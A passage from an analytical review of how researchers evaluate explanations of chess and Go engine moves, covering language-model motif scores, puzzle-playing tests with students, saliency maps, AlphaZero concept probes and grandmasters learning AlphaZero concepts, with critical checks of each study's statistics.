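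Many trivial statements separate these two groups, such as the one about the pawn on d6 after cxd4. To catch them, Press and Golubev add eight nearby negatives. These follow the better move almost to the end, but at a late turn the player with the advantage chooses a weaker move, and Stockfish's best reply erases the advantage. A nearby negative looks much like a positive, so a statement that only records which of the two moves came first will be true of both.

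A language model receives four positives and four negatives and writes up to three motifs, each as a short Python function that returns true or false for any board. It receives no nearby negatives. The test uses the other eight positives, the other eight negatives and the eight nearby negatives. Each motif should return true on the positives and false on both kinds of negatives.

### The lowest of three accuracies

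The generalization score is the lowest of the motif's accuracies on the three groups. These invented results show why an average would be too generous:

| Motif | Positives | Negatives | Nearby negatives | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True of every board | 8/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Records only which move came first | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Slightly better than that | 7/8 | 8/8 | 2/8 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
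| Tracks the advantage | 7/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 0.92 | 0.875 |

The score is hard to interpret because it has no fixed chance level. A function that answered arbitrarily on each board, as if by tossing a coin, would get about four of eight right in each group. The lowest of its three counts would average 2.8, for a score of 0.35. No model's average in chess or Go is that high. A real motif often scores 0 because it tends to give the same answer on similar boards, so the lower averages don't mean that motifs are worse than coin tosses. But an average of 0.30 doesn't mean 30% of the way to a perfect explanation either. It would help to report how many motifs score 0 and how well an arbitrary function of the board does.

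Nearby negatives can also penalise a good reason. Suppose c4 wins a pawn, and Black later squanders the advantage by putting a rook on a useless square. The extra pawn is a sound reason to prefer c4 to d4, but it is still there after the bad rook move, so the motif returns true on the nearby negative and loses marks. The two plies that separate a nearby negative from its positive counterpart never include a capture, so counting material cannot distinguish the two positions. A high score therefore requires a motif that detects whether the advantage still exists, which a good reason for choosing one move over another need not do.

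### How BinProp finds motifs

When Press and Golubev asked language models for motifs directly, most of the answers fit only the boards in the prompt. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, gave a motif that checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. BinProp instead has the model build a collection of general motifs before anyone asks it about a particular move.

The collection uses 200,000 Lichess positions from strong players' games. Half are clearly better for the player to move (by 125 to 250 centipawns) and half are clearly worse. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it is true in each half. The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points.

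The program keeps a motif if the gap is more than one point. If more than 70% of the better positions where a new motif holds also satisfy an old one, the program treats the two as duplicates and keeps only the one with the larger gap. The model receives the result of each round, often with boards where the motif went wrong, and tries again.

To explain a move, the program checks the collected motifs against the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. The program multiplies the fit by the gap and picks the three motifs with the highest products. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then helps turn them into readable prose, and a script checks the prose for misplaced pieces and wrong material counts. The generalization score comes from the Python functions and doesn't measure the prose.

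### Scores in chess and Go

Press and Golubev tested eight language models and used KataGo in place of Stockfish for Go:

| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.149 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.274 |
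| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |

BinProp raised every average, and in chess the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero for every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro (−0.4 to +8.8 percentage points). In Go, the directly prompted models again focused on coordinates, such as three black stones on a particular segment of the board. BinProp found motifs that players would recognise, including how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties (empty points next to the group).

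The two methods start from different information, though. A model that answers directly has eight boards to learn from, while BinProp has 200,000 scored positions and 100 attempts.

The comparison with earlier methods is even less equal. Press and Golubev had Fable 5 translate commentary from CCC, the system by Kim and colleagues, into Python motifs, which scored 0.051. Plans from Cui and colleagues' method scored 0.024, or 0.028 with extra help. Those plans tell a player which moves to make against which replies. That is hard to express as a property of a board several moves later, so the low scores probably reflect the format more than the quality of the plans.

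A motif can also generalize without being the reason for the move. A player with a large advantage usually has the safer king and more legal moves, whatever produced the advantage. If c4 is good because it wins a pawn, Black's pieces may still be more active in most of the positive examples, so a motif about activity would pass the test even though activity isn't the reason c4 is good.

One of the paper's own experiments suggests that this happens. For four models, Press and Golubev compared BinProp's selection of motifs with random choice among motifs that fit at least half of the positives and half of the negatives in the prompt. Random choice did slightly better for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (22.1% against 21.4%), Qwen3.5 (17.7% against 17.4%) and GLM-5.2 (24.0% against 23.3%), and equally well for Kimi-K3. So the ranking adds nothing measurable once a motif roughly fits the position.

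### Agreement with Stockfish and with masters

Press and Golubev also checked whether higher-scoring motifs contain more useful chess knowledge. They repeatedly drew sets of ten motifs and fitted a formula that predicts Stockfish's centipawn score by adding up a weight for each motif that holds in a position. They then tested each formula on pairs of positions, one reached by Stockfish's best move and the other by a weaker move from the same position, and counted how often it gave the best move's position the higher score. This happened more often for sets with a higher average generalization score, with a correlation of 0.66.

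The correlation shows that the score isn't arbitrary. But the two measures overlap, since both give higher scores to motifs that separate the continuations of a move Stockfish rates as better from those of one it rates as worse. The correlation doesn't show that people find the motifs enlightening.

Press and Golubev asked their fifteen titled players to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one written by direct prompting and one by BinProp. Without seeing the methods or scores, the players chose the explanation that better accounted for why one position was better for White or Black. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 60.8% of 232 choices, with a wide 95% interval of 49.8% to 71.5%.

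If the choices were independent, the interval would run from about 55% to 67%. It is wider because the masters answered overlapping sets of questions. Thirteen of the fifteen masters chose the higher-scoring explanation more often than not, but this isn't decisive, because a few questions with an obviously better explanation could sway many masters at once. The interval accounts for this by treating the questions, as well as the masters, as a sample. To narrow it to five points either way, a study would need about 1,100 choices, with more masters and more questions.

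When the masters all agreed, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation 77.5% of the time (52.9% to 95.2%). Selecting only unanimous questions could produce this rise by itself, as with the preference for BinProp.

The difference between the two scores is more informative. On questions with at least 75% agreement, masters preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 63.7% of their answers when the scores differed by at least 0.25. This share rose to 73.2% for a difference of at least 0.5 and to 76.9% for at least 0.75. A valid score should show this pattern, although the groups overlap and get smaller as the minimum difference rises.

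The masters also read the prose, while the score depends only on the code behind it, so some of them may have preferred the better-written text. They compared positions rather than moves, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted the motif as the reason for a move such as c4. Press and Golubev point out that the score doesn't test whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning. The masters' choices can't test this either. No Go players took part.

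### Playing a puzzle from a description

A player who learns that Black's king will be safer after the best move still has to find the move. Cui and colleagues therefore judge a description by how well someone plays with it. Their test, Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing, works like this:

1. The player reads the description and makes the first move of a puzzle.
2. The engine lists its three best replies for the opponent.
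3. The player answers each reply, and the engine scores the three resulting positions.
4. The test continues from the position that is worst for the player, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends.

The Lichess formula converts the engine's score for the final position into a win chance between 0 and 1, called the player score. Suppose the player's answers to the three replies lead to win chances of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. The test continues from the position with the 0.30 win chance. If the test had included only the engine's top-ranked reply, and that had led to 0.90, it would have missed that the description doesn't help the player against another reply.

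Cui and colleagues illustrate the same danger with noughts and crosses, where one set of rules for the second player draws against an opening in the centre but can lose to an opening in the corner. Trying every reply would reveal all such gaps but take far too long, so their procedure tries only some. In a five-ply puzzle, it needs seven moves from the player (1 + 3 + 3), but would need 13 (1 + 3 + 9) if it followed all three replies throughout. The result is an upper limit on how well the player would do against the most damaging replies, because trying more replies can only lower it.

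### Language models as players

Cui and colleagues first used two OpenAI language models, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, both to write descriptions and to play from them. The writer received either the engine's shortened tree of moves or a few concept keywords, such as "fork", that Lichess attaches to the puzzle. These are the average scores on 100 puzzles:

| What the player receives | o3 plays | gpt-oss-120b plays |
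|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| The engine's tree of moves | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| o3's description of the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same, revised after criticism by o3 | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| gpt-oss-120b's description of the keywords | 0.519 | 0.253 |
| gpt-oss-120b's description of the tree | 0.795 | 0.619 |
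| The same, revised after criticism by gpt-oss-120b | 0.678 | 0.525 |

The best possible score is 0.877. Descriptions of the tree helped both players a great deal, while the keywords did not help o3. The weaker player did benefit from o3's description of the keywords, but Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added concrete moves of its own, not all of them good. In one puzzle, both writers recommended that Black's queen capture on b5 or b7, although Black's only legal capture was to take a rook with the king.

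Revision by o3 helped, but revision by gpt-oss-120b made things worse. In the same puzzle, gpt-oss-120b's revised text was much longer and described Black's position as lost, although the engine's line leaves Black well ahead.

The engine's tree contains moves but no reasons, yet o3 played as well from it as from the best prose, and gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.05 higher with the best prose. A high player score therefore shows that the description conveyed the moves, but not that the player or the writer understood why they work.

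The language models also do not simply follow what they read. Cui and colleagues repeated the test with Chinese chess, which o3 plays poorly. o3 scored 0.083 unaided and 0.453 with the full tree of moves in front of it. A player who followed the tree would have scored close to the maximum possible, 0.651. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 treats the tree as a hint and falls back on its own weak play.

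### Students as players

Thirty university students then took the same kind of test. Cui and colleagues chose 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids* and used the book's solutions as the human-written descriptions. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's description of the engine's tree. The puzzles rotated between the three conditions, so no condition had only easy ones.

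The students couldn't sit with the researchers while the program chose the next branch. They instead submitted a move for every position they could reach by playing correctly against up to three replies at each turn. If a student went wrong on the branch that the test would have followed, scoring stopped there. This can only make the scores higher than those from the full procedure. For a fair comparison, o3 played the same puzzles under the same rule:

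| Player | Opponent's replies tried | No help | Book's solution | o3's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3 | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 | 3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |
| Students | 1 | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| o3 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

The maximum is 0.722. Both kinds of description helped the students, which is the clearest result of the study.

With three replies, students in all three rating groups did better with the book, while o3 did better with its own text. With one reply, the students and o3 both did better on average with o3's text, although the strongest students scored almost the same with either. Cui and colleagues infer that o3's descriptions convey the main line well but may prepare people less well for other replies. They also conclude that language models and people may need different descriptions.

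That may be right, but the students' scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, so an average over 30 students has a standard error of about 0.023. The difference between the two descriptions is 0.018 with three replies and 0.031 with one. With differences this small, the students' change of preference could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that a researcher who tested descriptions only on o3 would greatly overestimate how much they help people. With three replies, o3's description raised its own score by 0.232 and the students' by 0.076. With one reply, o3 scored the maximum using that description, while the students averaged 0.604.

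In one puzzle given to the players, White's queen takes a knight on d5. If Black's queen recaptures, a knight check on c7 wins the queen back. The book mentions the sacrifice, the fork and the net gain of a piece in one sentence. The o3 description gives an answer to each of three possible replies, but it calls the knight on d5 a pawn, which can confuse a reader. Both texts name the first move, so a beginner could play it without understanding either explanation.

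### Puzzles with saliency maps

Puri and colleagues ran an earlier test of usefulness with highlighted pieces. Forty players rated 1600–2000 received fifteen puzzles from Chess.com with an average difficulty of 1800. Some puzzles came without a map and others with a map made by SARFA or one of the two older methods:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
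| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

Players did worse with a bad map than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

The paper's text contradicts its table on the other older method, the maps of Iyer and colleagues. According to the text, these maps are marginally better than none because they highlight few pieces, but in the table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took longer. According to the paper's introduction, SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts the time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table in any obvious way.

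SARFA's advantage of 15.7 percentage points over no map is more believable, but still uncertain. If the 600 answers were independent and split evenly among the four conditions, the 95% interval would be about 5 to 26 points. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only fifteen puzzles, and a map that happened to suit two or three of them would shift the average.

SARFA's maps also contain information about the answer, because the program computes each map from the move that Stockfish would play. In the queen sacrifice on h7, the map highlights the queen. A player who sees this may try queen moves first and find the sacrifice without noticing that the bishop guards g6. Showing some players a board with only the moving piece highlighted would reveal how much of the benefit comes from this hint.

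### Players' judgements of LLAMIA

Harini and colleagues had their twelve players read and rate comments instead of solving puzzles with them. The players preferred LLAMIA to the version that receives Leela's output only as text, by a wider margin on insight than on accuracy. LLAMIA's lead on accuracy was still large, at 1.1 points on a five-point scale, although the paper describes the two systems as comparable in factual accuracy and attributes the players' preference mainly to strategic insight. The players may have found LLAMIA's comments more insightful partly because they contained fewer mistakes.

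In another part of the study, the players played the two systems over the board and judged whether their opponent was human. They identified LLAMIA as a program in 39% of trials and the text-only version in 72%. Harini and colleagues emphasise that LLAMIA had no supervision from human moves, but one of the six tasks in their benchmark is to predict the moves that people play, and the training rewards success on each task. A system can also choose moves that look human and still explain them badly, so this result doesn't show how good the comments are.

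### QUEEN's moves and variations

Bhaskar and colleagues test the parts of QUEEN's explanations that an engine can check, which are the recommended move and the principal variation. To measure accuracy, they had QUEEN play four games against each of eight engines. It reached an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Thirty-two games is a small sample, and three of the opponents were at least 600 points weaker than QUEEN, so the games against them reveal little about its strength. The rough 95% margin is 160 points either way, or somewhat less if many games ended in draws. QUEEN's lead over the other language models is far larger than this margin, but the gap to the median grandmaster is only 33 points, so QUEEN could be clearly weaker or clearly stronger than a typical grandmaster.

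To measure what they call substantiation, Bhaskar and colleagues had Stockfish check every move of the predicted variations. They count a move as a mistake if it loses at least 10 percentage points of win chance, the level at which ACT-Eval's inaccuracies begin. These are the shares without a mistake on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 positions from ordinary games:

| Model | Puzzles, first move | Puzzles, whole variation | Ordinary positions, first move | Ordinary positions, whole variation |
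|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |

QUEEN leads in every column, but mainly because it finds a sound first move more often. When its first move in a puzzle was sound, the rest of the variation was also free of mistakes 75% of the time (68.8 / 91.6), compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for GPT-5.6 Sol. QUEEN may have had harder variations to complete, since its sound first moves probably include puzzles where the others got the first move wrong. The length of the variations also affects these figures, because longer ones leave more chances for mistakes.

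An accurate variation shows what happens after the move, which is useful to readers who can interpret it, but the accompanying prose can still be false. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored how well the prose used chess concepts and avoided invented facts, QUEEN averaged 2.76 out of 5, below Gemini (3.30) and GPT-5.6 Sol itself (3.61). Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that false claims about motifs can persist through QUEEN's training.

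They also worried that QUEEN might copy the move preferred by the Leela network inside it and attach an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This rules out simple copying, but the reasons QUEEN gives may still not have influenced its choice.

### Separating the reason from the move

In the ending with White's king on d4, White's pawn on e4 and Black's king on e7, the hint "play Ke5" gives any reader the winning move. Adding an explanation of the opposition can't raise the reader's score on this position, and neither can adding a false claim about the centre. A study of usefulness should therefore include some players who receive only the move and others who receive the move with a plausible but false reason. If both groups do as well as players given the correct explanation, the test has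 measured only the effect of being told the move.

In a more demanding test, researchers could show players the ending with an explanation of Ke5, then move Black's king to d7 and ask them to play without help. Kd5 now takes the opposition and wins, while Ke5 only draws because Black takes the opposition with Ke7. Players have a good chance of finding Kd5 if they understood the reason for Ke5, but will fail if they only memorised the move. Schut and colleagues similarly tested their four grandmasters on new positions. Such a test also needs a group that studies the first ending without an explanation, since players can improve just from seeing the solution.

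## Judging ideas that experts do not already have

Chess players have long known about the opposition, so a master who explains Ke5 will probably mention it, and an explanation that also mentions it can earn credit. But engines also play moves whose point no player has described yet, and a reference based on existing analysis can't include that point. A correct explanation of such a move could have an atomic recall of 0, and a master might well rate it as wrong. This is a serious limit, because new ideas are what a strong player would most like to learn from an engine.

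### Explanations that came after the moves

In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played the 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players usually choose the third or fourth. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) recall in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that the move surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to Press and Golubev, AlphaGo's team estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

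Suppose researchers had shown the position to 1,000 strong players before the game, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's Move 37. The probability that at least one of them would have chosen it is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or just under 10%. So even a panel that large would probably have explained only other moves. Commentators could work out the purpose of Move 37 only after they had seen it.

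Something similar happened in chess. When the opponent has castled kingside, AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn all the way to h6, where it restricts the king. The chess masters Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games and described this "march of the rook's pawn" in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. A reference written in 2016 couldn't have included their account, but one written today might, so the same explanation could score differently against each. Researchers should therefore report when the experts wrote their analysis. Chernev's book, the main source of gold atoms in *Hallucinations on the Board*, first appeared in 1957.

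Sadler and Regan worked backwards from moves AlphaZero had played. Their explanation makes sense of the games, but it doesn't establish what in the network led to the pawn moves.

### Probing a network for human concepts

Researchers can also look for ideas in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers produce for a position. A concept probe tests whether one layer's activations contain information about a concept that players already have:

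1. **Label positions.** A program gives every position a value for the concept, for example 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise.
2. **Train the probe.** The researchers run the network on these positions and record the layer's activations, z₁, z₂ and so on. They then fit weights so that w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b predicts the label. The network itself doesn't change.
3. **Test it.** The probe predicts the labels of positions that played no part in its training.

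Kim and colleagues used such classifiers to choose the concepts for CCC's comments. Earlier, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had used probes to find out what AlphaZero learned from self-play alone. They also took labels from Stockfish 8's evaluation, and wrote programs to label another 116 concepts. They drew positions from 100,000 human games, then trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer of the network and for versions saved during a million-step training run.

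A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the concept, for instance because the concept is easy to read from the board itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw board and on the layers of an untrained network. These probes did poorly for many concepts. Probes of the trained network did little better until about 32,000 training steps. After that, their accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer and typically levelled off by the tenth of the network's 20 blocks.

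So AlphaZero's network contains much of what players would recognise as chess knowledge, although it never saw a human game. But the levelling off means the listed concepts account mainly for the first half of the network. McGrath and colleagues think the later blocks either select the move or compute something that isn't on their list. They also tried a method that splits the activations into recurring patterns without needing labels. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of the network's computation they represent.

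Some of the probes' mistakes may reflect useful information that the network represented but the labels left out. One probe predicted Stockfish 8's total score for a position, and in 12 of its worst errors it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12 positions, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead when it evaluates a position, while Stockfish 8 leaves captures like this to its search. A new idea in the network would also appear as an error in this kind of test.

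### Kramnik's account of the training

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, studied games between four versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training. The researchers generated 100 games for each pairing:

| Training steps | Results of the later version | Main difference according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | The later version understands the value of the pieces |
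| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | It judges king safety better when the two sides have different material |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | It knows much better which attacks will succeed |

The results in the last row add up to only 80 games, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

Kramnik gave his assessment before he saw the paper's other results, so it is a useful check on them. In a separate calculation, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material and space began to matter after about 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. Kramnik described roughly the same order. He also noticed behaviour that a single concept score would miss. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an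 attack, defended well and won with the extra material.

He was only one expert, though, and the main text doesn't specify whether he knew which version had trained longer. A player who knew might expect to see crude material errors first and subtler ones later. A second grandmaster could check for this effect by studying the games without that information.

The agreement between Kramnik's analysis and the probes is good evidence that AlphaZero learned something like the human concept of king safety. But both rely on the same vocabulary, so neither can reveal an idea that has no name yet.

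### Information the network may not use

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the information affects the network's choice of move. A network has to represent where its bishops are to move them, so a probe could detect the bishop pair even if having both bishops did not raise the network's evaluation of the position.

AlphaZero provides a real example. Stockfish 8 has a term called imbalance, which scores the combination of pieces each side has. Probes could predict it from the early layers of AlphaZero's network but not from the last layer before the outputs. In the calculation with six concepts, imbalance also had almost no weight by the end of training. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes. Finding causes would take interventions like those on the Leela network.

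A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level, using 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled by hand for six concepts. Chess960 shuffles the starting position, so the network couldn't rely on familiar openings. The early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

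Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". That is possible, but the deeper layers might also discard information about the centre after using it to choose a move, or store it in a form that the probes can't read. Low probe accuracy on human concepts therefore doesn't show that the network has replaced them with other concepts.

### Finding a concept without a label

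Schut and colleagues, whose study first appeared as a preprint in 2023, search for concepts that nobody has labelled. They start from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, they take the line that AlphaZero prefers and a weaker line, one that the search valued less or explored less often. They then look for a concept vector v, a list of weights that gives the activations in the strong line a higher score than those in the weak line at every step t:

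minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v · z(strong, t) ≥ v · z(weak, t) for every t

Here v · z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Minimising the sum of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the vector uses few activations. As printed, the inequalities also allow a vector of all zeros, so the actual computation presumably requires some minimum difference.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with these values:

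| Step | Strong line | Weak line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

Only the first number is higher in the strong line at both steps, so the vector (1, 0, 0) separates the lines, with scores of 2 against 1 at the first step and 4 against 1 at the second. Schut and colleagues searched layers of AlphaZero that have 16,384 activations each, and the result is an unnamed direction in that space.

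They also compare the strong line with weak lines that branch off one or more moves later. This should remove vectors that only reflect how the lines began, much as the nearby negatives do for Press and Golubev. When a plan is good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality so that the concept is weaker in the strong line.

To focus on ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers started from positions in its games where two strong versions disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it could expect to score about 61% in a match against the other.

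### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

Many of these vectors turn out to be useless or familiar, and Schut and colleagues filter them in two ways.

The first filter is teachability. For each concept, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a weaker one. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's first choice on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that it has something to learn. The researchers train the student on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

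As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved less on the prototypes than the students who trained on prototypes, which suggests that the prototypes share something a network can learn. But the students who trained on prototypes also improved more than the control students on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from the prototypes being more instructive in general.

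The second filter is novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and on positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. For each concept, they tried to reconstruct the vector from k of the directions in each set:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

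They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

The filter measures whether an idea is typical of AlphaZero's games, not whether players know it. Grandmasters may know that a sacrifice is sound and still avoid it because the follow-up is too difficult with five minutes left. The idea would be rare in human games and could pass as new. Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty is partly subjective and that a new concept may be closely related to known ones. They chose a numerical measure to avoid arguments over wording. Experts still have to judge whether an idea that passes the filter is new to them.

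### Four grandmasters as students

No expert could write an answer key for these concepts, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's moves as the answers and tested whether experts could learn to find them. Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, in three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
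3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four per concept.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. They count 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which seems to include the first set twice. These are the numbers of puzzles on which the player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
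|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6%, which would fit 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15. Overall, the players' success rate rose from 25% (13 of 52) to 47% (24 of 51). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

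In one first-phase puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, and moves it to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. This seemingly pointless detour matters in one line, where White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because Black's king is weak, but would be lost if Black's pawn were not on h6.

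A reference based on the grandmaster's choice would cover the bishop's development and control of the centre, so an explanation of AlphaZero's move in terms of the pawn on h6 would match none of it. But the claim about the pawn is easy to check, because an engine can evaluate the position with the pawn on h6 and still on h7. The player improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

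### Did the players learn the concepts?

The study gave players new positions in the last phase, so they couldn't succeed by remembering moves. Because the assignment was random, any difference in difficulty between the two sets is due to chance.

With so few puzzles, though, chance can affect the results a lot. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the overall gain of 22 points would run from about 4 to 40. Nearly half of the net gain of 11 puzzles came from the first grandmaster, whose score started at zero and so could not fall. If each player had an even chance of doing better the second time, all four would improve in one study out of 16.

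Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. But this standard error is too small for the results they describe, in which scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Even if the net gain of 11 puzzles were spread as evenly as possible within that pattern, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of about seven. It may still be more than chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

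The players may also have learned something other than the concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just conclude that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles. The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the paper describes none for the grandmasters.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a player considers three moves in every puzzle, one of which is always AlphaZero's, and that the most natural of the three is correct 25% of the time. A player who always rejects the natural move and picks one of the other two at random would score 37.5%, compared with 25% for a player who always chooses it. That 12.5-point gain would be more than half of the improvement in the study, and it would require no understanding of a concept.

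Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players are arguably less susceptible to it than weaker players because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. That is a reasonable point about general habits, but even a world champion can learn something about how a particular set of puzzles was chosen. The researchers also mention differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking as possible influences. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

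A better control might not need more grandmasters. Two players could each study a different concept, then solve new puzzles on both. If each improved mainly on the concept they studied, a general preference for strange moves couldn't explain the result.

The scoring is also limited because a player gets credit only for AlphaZero's move, so a different move of nearly equal strength counts as a failure. Higher scores could partly reflect better imitation of AlphaZero's style. An engine could measure how much each move lowers the player's chance of winning, which would show whether the players' moves became stronger as well as more similar to AlphaZero's.

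### The grandmasters as witnesses

The players also wrote comments on each puzzle, in which they could report what they had considered, what surprised them and whether AlphaZero's line made sense. In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and later pushes a pawn to b4, in front of its own king. The grandmaster gave conventional reasons for the queen move, such as guarding a pawn, but called the later pawn push "not natural". This comment from a former or current world champion is good evidence that the idea is unusual, but weaker evidence that the player had learned a concept, because it concerns one line that the player had just seen.

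A concept should connect several positions, but the study lacks testimony on this point. The four players studied three, three, three and four concepts, which add up to the study's 13. No two players therefore worked on the same concept, so the study cannot show whether they would have described one in the same way.

Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions in the paper themselves. They describe the concept behind the bishop and queen puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description would fit a large share of good chess moves, and they acknowledge that it may not be clear what exactly the examples have in common. They also linked the concept's vector to named concepts and found connections with space and recaptures, but this translates a possibly new idea back into existing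 terms.

Researchers could test whether experts recognize a concept without asking them to name it. They could mix unseen prototypes of two concepts and have several grandmasters who have studied both sort them into two groups. Agreement among the players, measured with kappa, would show whether they see the same pattern, and agreement with AlphaZero's grouping would show whether that pattern is the one the vector captures. Letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero while they study, as Schut and colleagues suggest, would also help, because a player who prefers a natural move could find out what is wrong with it.

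The motifs that Press and Golubev extract from language models have the opposite problem. Each is a short program, so its definition is clear, but it is uncertain whether any are new. Press and Golubev measure a motif's uniqueness by its overlap with motifs from other language models, not with human knowledge. Among the motifs that separate better from worse positions well, the two most unusual by this measure are enemy pieces tied to passive defence and a badly placed enemy bishop or knight. Many chess books cover both ideas.

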